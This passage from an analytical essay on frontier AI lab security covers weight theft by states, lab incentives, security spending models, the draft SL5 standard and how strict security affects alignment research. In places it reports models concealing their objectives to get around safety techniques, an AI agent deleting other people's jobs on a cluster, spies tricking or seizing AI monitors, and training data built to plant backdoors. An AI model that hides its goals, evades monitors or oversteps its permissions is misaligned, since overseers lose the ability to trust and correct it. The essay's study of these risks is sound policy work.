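Kratsios also expects distillation to become less reliable as companies get better at detecting it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as the US restricts chips and cracks down on distillation. Stealing weights would then do more damage, because the thief would gain up to nine months instead of three or four.

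A state with enough chips could also steal algorithmic insights and train its own model. In their July 2026 study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways for an attacker to obtain such insights. The 20 experts they consulted thought that exploiting people, through spying or carelessness, was highly feasible even for the weakest attackers. Some said the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, is simple enough to leak in a chat at a party. The value of a stolen insight depends partly on how long others would take to discover it themselves, which may be weeks or years.

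The study allows for a lab that protects its weights to SL4 but its insights only to the equivalent of SL2. Such a lab could keep a rival state from copying its current model but still let that state learn how to build the next one. Insights can also help people who have few chips. Techniques for improving a finished model are often cheap, so a small team could apply them to an open-weight model without training one from scratch. The RAND researchers consider it highly contested whether the spread of general improvements in AI helps or harms society on balance.

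Theft gives the thief the largest advantage when the developer has not yet released the model. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, and release-date comparisons such as AISI's leave out the time a lab spends using a model privately. Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for four months before release, and open-weight models take another four months to match it. Someone who steals the model on the first day has its capabilities eight months before open-weight models do.

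The computing power used for training grows about fivefold a year, according to estimates that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite. Combined with the roughly threefold yearly gain from better methods, that is a fifteenfold increase per year, or roughly sixfold over eight months. If the stolen model can also automate AI research, the thief could use those months to build its successor.

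## Would labs protect their models enough without outside pressure?

Labs would probably pay to protect their models from criminals and competitors even without outside pressure. They have much less reason to pay for defenses that could stop a foreign intelligence service. A theft by spies might never be discovered, most of the harm would fall on other people, and the strictest precautions would slow a lab down relative to competitors that didn't take them.

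### Why a lab would pay for security

People who doubt that security is neglected can argue that labs already have a financial reason to protect their weights. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had committed to $895.4 billion of computing power. The company makes its money by selling access to its models, and a competitor with a copy of the weights could undercut it.

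Customers give labs another reason to be careful. Businesses give AI models confidential documents and code, so a break-in at the lab may expose their secrets too, and they can switch to another provider. Customers care about their own data rather than the weights, but many of the same measures, such as strict control of employee accounts, protect both.

Investors are also paying for models that thieves could copy. In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages are risk warnings, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic's models write a large and growing share of its code, and the company warns investors that a misbehaving model could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems.

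Frontier labs already buy security from specialists such as Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells them assessments, audits and red-teaming, in which hired experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda that three Irregular employees helped write with RAND, describes this business in its conflict-of-interest statement (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The labs also hire from intelligence agencies and pay outsiders who report flaws.

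Labs can afford this protection. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). A $10 million grant would add less than 0.01% to its remaining funds. If a security product is worth $10 million to Anthropic, the company can buy it without a foundation's help.

Even Brundage, who ranks security first, accepts part of this case. He writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that a major incident could destroy a company's reputation and so slow it down far more than precautions would have.

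CNAS thinks the labs invest heavily in protecting weights, while Anne Neuberger thinks they spend too little. Both could be right, because a budget that is generous for protecting a company's property can still be far too small for protecting everyone a theft might harm.

### Losses that fall on other people

Reputation gives a company a reason to prevent security failures only if people hear about them. Brundage points out that a lab may be hacked without the public ever finding out, in which case its users and the country suffer but the company suffers no consequences. OpenAI kept its 2023 breach from the public for more than a year. The lab itself may also not find out. The Next Web reported that Anthropic learned of its contractors' improper access only through an outside tip.

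This weakens the incentive to detect thefts as well as to prevent them. Better monitoring lets a company fix a vulnerability sooner, which is very useful against a criminal who will return. But if a spy has already copied the file, discovering the theft may mainly bring the company lawsuits and difficult conversations with officials.

Most of the damage from a stolen model would also fall on people outside the lab. If someone uses one to shut down a hospital, the hospital and its patients suffer the harm. They could sue the lab, but they would first have to discover that the attacker used a stolen model and show which lab it came from. The lab's losses are also limited, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. A disaster costing $2 trillion and one costing $20 trillion would both bankrupt a $1 trillion company, so it has no financial reason to treat the second as worse.

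Insurance often fills part of this gap, because insurers charge careful companies less and refuse to cover reckless ones. But it may not work for the largest AI disasters. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that covering a catastrophic AI incident may be beyond the capacity of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate." The warning concerns AI catastrophes in general, but one that began with a theft would be just as hard to insure.

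Anthropic's legal form ought to help. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct materially affects and with its purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally elects most of the board. Anthropic therefore has more reason than an ordinary company to consider harm to outsiders. It is hard to tell how much more, because a duty to "balance" interests doesn't set a level of security, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

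### The cost of tightening security alone

Security hurts a frontier lab mainly by slowing it down. Brundage gives the example that letting fewer employees access the weights makes it harder for some of them to contribute. Dividing research secrets among separate teams leaves fewer people looking at each problem. Staff complain even about routine measures such as company phones and two-factor authentication, and researchers who are annoyed enough can leave for a nearby competitor.

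When Brundage wrote the essay, in the months after DeepSeek's success in early 2025, he judged that no company led the main large language model race by more than a few months. A security measure that halved the pace of research would therefore be untenable. Few measures would slow research nearly that much, but adopting all of them at once would be very disruptive. Brundage says that companies tighten security gradually, as far as they think competition allows, and that this will not stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

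Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how much a lab will spend to avoid falling behind. Rijo reports that spending $5 billion on short-term computing capacity took the company from a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 to a $567 million loss in the third. If stricter security delayed a new model by a month, and the delay cost 5 percent of one quarter's revenue, the company would forgo $850 million, none of which would appear in the security department's budget.

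A delay could hurt a lab much more if being first helps it later. Mowshowitz reads the filing as laying out a business plan based on AI that improves itself, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI. He concludes that the company will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks labs' safety practices, applies the same reasoning to SL5, the top level of RAND's security scale. It argues that SL5 would be a heavy burden, especially because it would slow a company down, and that a company adopting it alone would become less competitive. One possible commercial reward is that a company with much better security could become the US government's favored supplier.

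Labs could in principle all tighten security together, but they can't see each other's defenses. A company that publishes every detail of its security helps attackers, and if it publishes only a rating, its competitors have to take its word for it. AI Lab Watch therefore expects each company to worry that the others are cutting corners, even if all of them have promised similar measures.

The companies have written this worry into their safety policies. AI Lab Watch quotes versions from 2025 or so in which all three leading labs left themselves a way out:

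| Company | When it might accept weaker safeguards | What it promised in that case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI has rigorously confirmed it | To say so publicly, stay more protective than that developer and avoid a meaningful increase in the risk of severe harm |
| Google DeepMind | Other organizations do not adopt similar protections | Nothing specific; it called its security levels recommendations for the whole industry |
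| Anthropic | Another developer reaches a dangerous capability, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | To acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

These clauses have some justification, because one company's precautions prevent less harm if a reckless competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. But this reasoning applies less well to security against theft than to safeguards against misuse. A competitor's lax security makes the world more dangerous only if someone steals its model, and until then, a second poorly guarded model gives thieves another target.

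Anthropic's *Security controls including securing model weights*, an older company page, recommends that governments use regulation to encourage strong cybersecurity at frontier labs. One would expect this from a company that wants better security but doesn't want to pay for it alone. A rule that bound every American lab would remove the disadvantage of going first relative to other American labs, but not relative to developers abroad.

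### How much security is worth buying

Economists have a standard way of working out what a company should spend on security, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb set out in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a company's expected loss is the probability of a breach multiplied by the amount it would lose in one. Spending more on security lowers that probability, but each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The company should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar.

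Gordon and Loeb found that for two broad families of curves linking security spending to risk, the best amount for a company to spend is never more than about 37 percent (1/*e*) of the loss it would expect with no extra spending. They also found that a company should not always focus on its most vulnerable information, because extremely vulnerable information can cost too much to protect.

The model covers only the company's own losses. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, added the losses that a breach imposes on outsiders. A company that ignores these losses spends less on security than is best for society. The extra spending that would be best for society also has a limit, about 37 percent of the expected loss to outsiders.

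An example with invented numbers, in millions of dollars, shows how large the gap can be. Suppose the probability that someone steals a model is

*P*(*z*) = 0.5 ÷ (0.01*z* + 1)

With no extra spending the risk is 50 percent, and the first $100 million cuts it to 25 percent. The total cost to the company is *z* + *P*(*z*) × *L*. It is lowest when

*z* = 100 × (√(0.005*L*) − 1)

If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, it should spend about $607 million on security, which leaves a 7.1 percent risk of theft. If the theft would cost society as a whole $100 billion, the right amount is about $2.136 billion, which leaves a 2.2 percent risk.

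The difference is $1,529 million. Spending it would reduce society's expected loss by about $4,835 million, an excellent investment for the public, but a company that considers only itself will refuse because its own expected loss would fall by only $483 million. A frontier lab could afford either $607 million, which is less than 4 percent of Anthropic's revenue in a single quarter, or $2,136 million, which is about 13 percent.

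The gap widens if some thefts go undiscovered or if security delays products. Suppose the company suffers its loss only when a theft is discovered, and one theft in five is. The company then acts as if *L* were 2,000. Or suppose that every dollar spent on security costs the company another dollar in delayed products.

| What the company takes into account | Best spending ($ million) | Remaining risk of theft |
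|---|---|---|
| Society's whole loss | 2,136 | 2.2% |
| Its own loss | 607 | 7.1% |
| Its own loss, with each dollar of security costing another in delay | 400 | 10.0% |
| Its own loss, if only one theft in five comes to light | 216 | 15.8% |

The real curve for a frontier lab is unknown, and it may not be smooth. RAND's higher levels require several independent layers of security, and a partly implemented measure may provide almost no protection. The model also assumes that the company cares only about average costs, which is a poor assumption when a loss could destroy it. A board that fears ruin would spend more than the table shows. Thieves may also turn to another lab if one becomes hard to rob, so part of what a lab gains by improving its security comes at its competitors' expense. This could lead a lab to spend more than the model predicts, but some of the extra money would only shift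 the risk to other labs.

### Is alignment work better rewarded?

Brundage believes that companies have even less incentive to invest in the standard of security they should be aiming for than to invest in safety. Brundage acknowledges that this comparison needs a fuller treatment.

Everyday alignment work pays labs better than security does. When a coding agent ignores its instructions or deletes the wrong files, the customer notices and may switch to another model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as research on making AI systems follow people's wishes, and it helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Protecting the weights doesn't improve the model's answers. Harm from a lab's own model is also easier to trace to the lab than harm done by a thief using a stolen copy.

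The advantage shrinks for the failures that worry alignment researchers most. A model that behaves well with customers but conceals a dangerous goal will sell as well as one without such a goal. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in its filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment may decline as a result. The company could miss such a flaw just as it could miss a theft. The harm would fall largely on the public, and insurers would be no better able to cover it than the harm from a theft. Thorough testing also delays products, as security measures do.

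In one respect, labs have a stronger incentive to invest in security than in alignment research. Securing its weights mainly protects a lab's own property, whereas publishing an alignment method helps competitors as much as the lab itself.

Brundage is therefore right about routine work, but at the demanding standard he has in mind, the incentives for security and alignment look much more alike. Labs earn little revenue from stopping a determined state or from ruling out a hidden goal that no customer has noticed. Poor incentives are as good a reason to put outside money and political effort into the harder parts of alignment as into security, so they don't show which should rank higher.

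### Which attackers a lab has reason to stop

A lab's incentives depend mostly on who the thief is.

| Attacker | What the lab stands to lose | Will it find out? | Incentive to stop the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | Ransom, customers' trust, the cost of repairs | Probably, since criminals demand money or sell what they took | Strong |
| Competitors | Sales and its lead | Possibly, if a suspiciously similar product appears | Strong |
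| States | Little directly, unless they pass the model to competing companies | Perhaps never | Weak |

The last row has an exception. If a state gave a stolen model to its own companies, the victim would have new competitors. American labs already bar users in China, so they would lose few sales there, but they could lose customers elsewhere. Anthropic's work against distillation suggests that labs respond to foreign competitors when they can see them. A state that kept the model for its spies and weapons designers would cost the lab almost nothing.

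Anthropic's ASL-3 standard divides attackers in much the same way, and the version quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* explicitly leaves out employees whom a state has compromised. The commercial incentives could explain this, but so could the fact that states are much harder to stop. Brundage cites a reported cost of about $1 billion for Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, and few criminals could spend that much on one operation.

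A lab's incentive to spend on security is even weaker against attackers who are hard to stop. Suppose that against a state, each dollar in the earlier example buys only a fiftieth as much protection, so that the risk is 0.5 ÷ (0.0002*z* + 1). A company with 10,000 to lose does best to spend nothing. Society, with 100,000 to lose, would do best to spend about 10,800, which would cut the risk from 50 percent to about 16 percent. A lab could therefore have a large, competent security department and spend the right amount for its shareholders, yet make no serious attempt to stop spies.

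However, different kinds of attackers can use some of the same routes. AI Lab Watch objects that a lab vulnerable to many of its own insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders, because an outsider can hack an insider's account. A lab that is serious about stopping criminals has to close some of the routes that spies would use, which gives the public a little protection against states without extra work by the lab.

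This means philanthropic money spent on security that labs already buy will achieve very little. In the example, the company wants 607 of security. If a foundation pays for 10 of it, the company can cut its own spending to 597 and be exactly as well protected as before, so the foundation's money would in effect go to the shareholders.

Making security cheaper works better. If research doubled the protection that each dollar buys, the company would spend only 450, but its risk would still fall from 7.1 percent to 5 percent. The company would get part of the benefit, and the public would get the rest. Brundage mentions single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many systems and makes work safer and easier. He wants governments and philanthropists to pay for tools that several labs could use, such as well-documented software that lets staff work with a model without being able to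 copy its weights. A single company has too little reason to develop these tools for everyone.

The agenda by Gekker and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They interviewed leaders in industry, government and civil society, who ranked possible projects with the help of an expert workshop. The three most cost-effective were an open collection of security tools and guidance, specifications for the most demanding red-teaming, and shared plans for responding to incidents. As the agenda discloses, Irregular could profit from some of these, especially the second. But every lab could use the results of all three, and no lab could charge the others for them. The ranking by importance includes government partnerships to pay for measures that no company could justify commercially.

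Donors and advocates can also try to change labs' incentives. Methods for auditing a lab's security, which came seventh in the ranking by importance, could let companies prove to each other that they had kept their promises. AI Lab Watch suggests that each company announce what level of security it would adopt if it had no competitors. That would cost almost nothing and would show how much of the shortfall a common rule could remove. Better detection and disclosure would also help. In the example, if every theft came to light instead of one in five, the company would raise its security spending from $216 million to $607 million without any donor funding.

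## Can labs become secure against states in time?

Within a few years, labs could probably make their weights much harder for states to steal. But if the labs' own forecasts are right, they are unlikely to reach SL5 before AI systems can automate AI research. Some experts doubt that any defense would hold against a top state, while others expect AI to make security much easier. Either view, if correct, weakens the case for spending heavily on SL5 now, because the effort would either fail or soon cost much less.

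### Why some experts think it is hopeless

A defender has to block every route an attacker might try, because the attacker needs only one to work. In the 2024 talk, Ladish gave the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property cost the United States more than $50 billion. Chinese hackers stole many of the plans by breaking into some of the project's less secure contractors and using that access to reach others.

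A frontier lab also depends on chips, code and data from many suppliers, and any of these could contain a flaw that only an attacker knows about. RAND cites an earlier study of such flaws, called zero-days, in which the median one stayed hidden from outsiders for five years after an exploit developer found it. Chinese law requires people who discover these flaws to tell the state before the software's maker. A government may therefore have dozens of zero-days at once, and defenses that stop an attacker with two can fail against an attacker with fifty.

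Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that labs can't stop sophisticated state attackers, or could do so only by slowing research too much to be worth it. He considers this a reasonable view. Iran, for example, had taken great care to protect the uranium enrichment complex that Stuxnet sabotaged. Some of the experts RAND consulted were just as pessimistic about stopping a top state. The experts also disagreed about how many people could safely have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

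A rough calculation shows what each side has to believe. Suppose an attacker has 38 routes to the weights, one for each attack vector on RAND's list. Suppose also that every route passes through all the independent security layers that RAND's checklists require, and that each layer fails one time in four.

| Layers | Chance that a given route works | Chance that at least one of 38 routes works |
|---|---|---|
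| 2 (SL3) | 6.25% | 91% |
| 4 (SL4) | 0.39% | 14% |
| 8 (SL5) | 0.0015% | 0.06% |

The failure rate is invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on it. Extra layers help enormously as long as they fail independently. If a state has a 10 percent chance of recruiting an administrator who can switch off all eight layers, its chance of success is at least 10 percent, and adding a ninth layer that the same person controls would not lower that minimum. Pessimists in effect assume that a top state can always find some way to defeat all the layers at once.

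### Why large files are easier to guard

Brundage replies that labs don't have to protect everything. He would concentrate on the weights of the most capable models, which are easier to protect because they are very large and almost nobody needs direct access to them. Even a lab's own researchers can usually send the model a request and read the answer instead.

A lab can keep a model's weights in a data center and limit how much data can leave it. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, a thief who used the entire allowance would need 2,000 days, or about five and a half years, to get them out. A thief could shorten that time by compressing the weights before sending them.

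The limit still leaves room for useful work, because a gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of text, enough for 1,000 researchers to each receive 250,000 tokens a day. A public product is harder to protect this way. Ten million customers who each receive 1,000 tokens a day would need about 40 gigabytes a day, and at that rate 2 terabytes could leave in 50 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly over such limits. Some called them incredibly useful and nearly painless, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. The favorable view is more plausible for a model that a lab uses only internally, and the critical view for one with millions of customers.

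Output limits do almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights, because a one-megabyte document could leave in less than 90 seconds under the same limit. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of these secrets would cost too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They think that labs can make meaningful improvements at every level, mainly by restricting who knows a complete method, but that stopping capable states could require isolated sites and intensive vetting.

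Brundage also points to valuable things that people have managed to protect. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, routinely protect private keys that would be worth billions of dollars to a thief. Governments have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years guarding nuclear weapons while keeping them ready for use.

Neither comparison is exact. A private key is tiny and performs a fixed operation, so its owner can lock it inside a sealed device. A frontier model runs on many chips, and its developers constantly change the surrounding code. RAND recommends developing similar sealed devices for AI, but they would have to work at a much larger scale. The nuclear example is also better evidence that labs can protect weights than that they can protect insights, since spies did obtain secrets from the Manhattan Project.

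Brundage's goal is to make stealing a model cost much more than recreating it. That standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive. Security that forces a thief to spend $1 billion would meet it for a model that cost $100 million to train, but not for one that cost $5 billion.

### The draft SL5 standard

The most detailed public plan for reaching SL5 is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote for the SL5 Task Force. The Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, had about 40 participants that May and now has a technical group of 100, including security engineers from frontier labs. The paper's acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, with a note that being listed does not imply endorsement.

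The March 2026 document is version 0.1 and covers only measures that take years to prepare, so a lab would need many others as well. The measures are meant to defend against an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. This attacker can spend years and up to $1 billion on a single operation, with help from state infrastructure and access built up over decades. The document is mainly for labs approaching fully automated AI research.

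Such a lab would run its most sensitive work on a network with no connection to the outside world. Within this network, it would keep the weights in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building. Only tested and cryptographically signed code could run in an enclave, so researchers could not type in commands and experiment freely. AI systems could still write and run experiments elsewhere on the isolated network, in confined environments with limited privileges.

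Hardware would cap the data leaving each enclave, so the limit would hold even if an intruder controlled the software. The lab could save bandwidth by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or sending out only summarized results. Anything too large for the cap would have to travel on encrypted physical media. Links between buildings would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, in case one had a flaw.

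The draft also has requirements for chips, buildings, people and data:

- **Chips:** Data would stay encrypted until it was inside the AI chip, and the chip would refuse to let the host computer read its memory, even if an attacker had full control of that computer. Today's chips fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for some of these protections, and commercial chipmakers do not plan for physical attacks.
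- **Buildings:** Sensitive areas would follow US intelligence standards for secure rooms, with continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding against radio signals, and entrances that stop one person from following another in. Wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, windows would be forbidden.
- **People:** Staff would fall into five tiers according to their access. Those in the top tier would go through interviews, intensive monitoring and restrictions on later jobs. At least two of them would have to be present in a sensitive area at all times.
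- **Data:** The lab would hold all outside data in a separate area and check it for hidden attacks, such as training examples designed to plant a backdoor in the model.

The Task Force wants to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, meaning that any lab that chose to operate at that level could do so within six months. According to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, the Task Force's team is now building prototypes of SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs.

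Several problems could make the plan fail. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit monitoring, and labs would find it hard to screen their many foreign employees to the same standard. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the Task Force, said US clearance procedures are too slow for the industry and that labs could not replace their foreign staff.

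Checking data for hidden attacks is an unsolved research problem, and the draft acknowledges that the best current methods fail against sophisticated attackers. It is also unclear whether even two encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a state. If they can't, labs may be unable to spread a training run across several sites, because the computers exchange too much data to carry by hand. Suitable chips may not arrive in time either.

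In 2025, Thiergart raised the more basic question of whether a lab could serve a model to users at SL5 at all. The draft mostly avoids this question by planning for internal use. It assumes that a model capable of automating research will earn more by doing research than by serving customers. If that is wrong, a lab would give up a lot of revenue by keeping its best model on an isolated network.

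### Can AI do the work later?

Brundage's case for starting early assumes that AI will speed up safety research much more than work on chips, buildings and vetting. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, had already argued for the opposite view in June 2024. In *Access to powerful AI might make computer security radically easier*, he points out that any lab with a model dangerous enough to need extreme security will also have that model's help.

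He is thinking more of precautions that take too much human labor today than of AI fixing software. An AI could read every command an employee types, block the most suspicious and refer others to a colleague. It could also take over risky tasks, so that a system administrator would describe a change in plain English and no longer have the power to make it directly.

Labs could also limit each person and program to exactly the access they need. Tools for this already exist, but setting them up is so tedious that few organizations outside the military bother. Finally, AI could investigate the many minor alarms that security teams have no time for. These measures all target insiders, but Shlegeris notes that most outside attackers begin by impersonating an insider.

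Shlegeris was "very unsure" whether these methods would radically reduce the overall risk. But he thought a powerful AI that understood a lab's networks should make it possible to drastically cut the risk of insiders taking large amounts of data.

Commenters on the essay raised practical objections. An AI can't examine records that nobody keeps, and many organizations don't log some kinds of network traffic because there is too much of it. An employee who knows the lab monitors one tool may use another. Researchers may also refuse to change how they work. More worryingly, a spy could trick or take over the AI guard, then use its powers to erase evidence and lock out investigators.

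Shlegeris expected spies to have trouble perfecting such tricks, because a single failed attempt could expose them. But he acknowledged that they could practice at home on public models. AI guards are therefore more useful as one layer of security than as a replacement for other defenses.

AI models are far more capable now than when Shlegeris wrote, but labs don't always use them this way. Anthropic had powerful AI when an agent deleted other people's jobs on one of its clusters, but no automated system was watching. The company still had to connect a monitor to the right system and decide what the monitor should look for.

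AI has also made software flaws easier to find, for attackers as well as defenders. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, predicts an enormous benefit from models that automatically find and fix flaws. But it argues that nobody can teach a model to do this without also teaching it to attack, just as doctors can't learn to treat poisoning without learning how poisons work. In Epoch AI's Firefox test, for example, a model turned published fixes into working attacks.

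In *The Coming Hackastrophe*, the economist Robin Hanson reports that security experts think holes in insecure systems are much easier to find and exploit than to patch. He also expects AI to help companies rewrite their software with safer designs. A lab is well placed to benefit because it can repair its own code as soon as it finds a flaw, but it usually has to wait for suppliers to fix their products. *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, another essay on Schneier's website, predicts that AI tools will soon find flaws in commercial products without seeing the source code. The draft standard's weight enclaves would help by running as little software as possible, which leaves less to attack or repair.

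Encryption is another complication, given the NSA's December warning about AI companies' discoveries. US officials said the threat was neither immediate nor widespread, according to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), but large technology companies called for a faster move to quantum-resistant encryption. Labs building SL5 sites now would be wise to choose equipment whose encryption they can replace.

The evidence supports Shlegeris on software and Brundage on almost everything physical.

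| Task | How much could better AI speed it up? | Can it wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a lab's own software to be safer | A great deal | Partly, but known flaws need fixing now |
| Watching commands and investigating alarms | A great deal | The AI part can, but the logging and access controls it depends on can't |
| Designing and producing secure chips | Design somewhat, manufacturing less | No |
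| Constructing or converting buildings | A little | No |
| Vetting staff and changing how they work | A little | No |

Donors who accept this table should be wary of paying for a lot of ordinary software hardening that AI may soon do cheaply. Early money is better spent on the slow tasks. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip security features take years to develop and that a lab cannot influence a chipmaker's plans retroactively. Someone who expects robots or AI-run factories to transform construction and manufacturing within a few years would see less urgency even in the slow tasks, though a lab would still need its first secure site before those changes arrived.

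### The target date

The schedule is tight even if the Task Force succeeds. Its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. It also quotes Dario Amodei's January 2026 estimate that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation.

If a lab had the option to adopt SL5 at the beginning of 2028 and immediately spent six months doing so, SL5 would be in place about six months after the end of Amodei's range. If the option were ready only at the end of 2028, SL5 would be about 18 months late, and if it were ready at the end of 2029, two and a half years late. Both forecasts may be too early, because they come from companies that benefit when investors believe them. If automated AI research arrived in 2031 instead, SL5 would be in place on time.

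The labs' past progress suggests the Task Force's date is optimistic. In early 2024 Ladish guessed that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The reviews reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. These judgments came from different people using different methods, but they suggest the labs have gained less than one level in almost three years. To reach SL5 by the end of 2029, they would have to gain two more levels in about three years, each much harder to reach than the last.

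Ladish said in 2024 that some of the research and development might take five years. He took that figure from RAND's earlier work and hoped it was wrong. Five years from the Task Force's start in March 2025 would be March 2030. He also guessed, without much confidence, that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget. Protecting only the most capable model at a single site should cost less, which is another reason to accept Brundage's narrower goal.

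Thiergart said in 2025 that the effort was "probably about three years late" but could still succeed. Money alone may not make up for the lost time, because a large grant can pay for prototypes and chip research but can't make a lab move its best model onto an isolated network.

### What partial security is worth

Security short of SL5 is still valuable because even powerful states have limited resources. Ladish thinks they can break into almost any target but choose carefully because doing so is expensive. A zero-day may cost millions of dollars to develop, and every use risks revealing it to defenders, who can then fix the flaw. A state may try something else, such as distillation, if it would have to use several of its best zero-days to break into a lab.

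SL4 would be a major improvement because it should stop most of a leading cyber power's routine operations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national program that would protect AI systems from the "overwhelming majority" of attackers while preserving the option of SL5. Such a program would stop many thieves even if it never reached SL5.

SL4 could greatly reduce the risk of theft while a lab waits for SL5. Suppose SL5 arrives 18 months after a model that can automate AI research. If the chance of theft is 40 percent a year at the lab's existing level of security, the chance of losing the weights before SL5 arrives is about 54 percent. If SL4 cuts the yearly chance to 10 percent, the chance of losing them falls to about 15 percent. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a state might increase its efforts once it saw how valuable the model was. SL4 would then help less,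 because the lab would face the kind of top-priority operation that only SL5 is meant to stop.

Reaching SL5 late would also protect later models from theft and sabotage. That protection would matter less if a thief had already stolen a model and had enough chips to develop its successors, because securing the lab would not stop that development.

However, a half-finished security program may provide less than half of the protection, because, as RAND warns, strength against one kind of attack doesn't make up for weakness against another. A shielded building is of little use if a second copy of the weights sits on an ordinary server. RAND therefore advises labs to complete one level before spending heavily on the next, but to start early on any higher-level measures that take years. For a lab near SL3, that means fixing its everyday weaknesses now while ordering the chips and planning the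 buildings it will need for SL5.

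## What does strict security do to alignment research and outside scrutiny?

Strict security probably slows alignment research, though nobody has published a measurement of how much. It also makes a lab's claims harder to check, even when the lab gives outside evaluators access. But many controls against spies also help contain a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend), and protection against tampering keeps safety tests trustworthy.

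### How access limits slow research

In 2025 an employee of Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argued in a personal essay that many people in AI underestimate how much strict security would slow research. The employee expects it to slow both safety research and capabilities research (work on making models more powerful), but perhaps safety research more.

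Safety researchers have few general theories of alignment, so they mostly experiment on the most capable model available. They train it in different ways to see how it responds, or look for holes in the systems that monitor it. This work requires wide access to the model, and every extra person given access or type of experiment allowed makes the model easier to steal.

Under strict security, researchers would have to wait for approval to run some experiments or use new tools. They could discuss ideas with fewer colleagues and would see fewer results from other teams. They might also lose the use of the newest model as a research assistant, which would matter more as models improve.

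Waiting for approval slows research most when it consists of many short experiments. If an experiment takes two days and approval takes one, a researcher completes a third fewer experiments. For 20-day training runs, the same wait reduces the number completed by only about 5 percent. This somewhat supports the view that safety research would suffer more than capabilities research, but capabilities researchers also run many short experiments.

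The effect also depends on the type of safety research. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard confines training and mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) to the weight enclaves, where only tested and signed code can run. Interpretability also produces a lot of data. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token. A full record takes 2 megabytes per token, so a page of 500 tokens would use up a daily limit of 1 gigabyte. Researchers could analyze the data inside the enclave and take out only the results, but they would need approved code for each new analysis.

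Testing a monitor that reads a model's answers would be easier, because researchers could do it from the wider isolated network. Strict security would hardly affect theoretical work or experiments on open-weight models.

The important measure is how much safety research a lab has done by the time it builds a dangerous model. If security slows safety research by 20 percent and capabilities research by 10 percent, the lab will have done about 11 percent less safety research when it reaches a given level of capability. If security slows both by 20 percent, the lab will have done just as much safety research by that point but will get there later, and the main harm is that rivals may catch up.

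The evidence for these figures is thin, since neither the Apollo employee nor Brundage offers measurements. A lab could produce some by comparing how many experiments its safety and capabilities teams run before and after it tightens security.

In at least one case, a security measure blocked experiments on a model that safety researchers had strong reasons to study. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model behind most of the attack. Outside investigators could not query it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. But this was an emergency measure for one model, so it is weak evidence of how much routine controls hinder research or outside scrutiny.

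AI could reduce this slowdown, for example by reviewing requests in minutes instead of days. The Apollo employee thinks labs should accept the slowdown anyway, because they are building something that could do extreme harm.

### What outsiders can check

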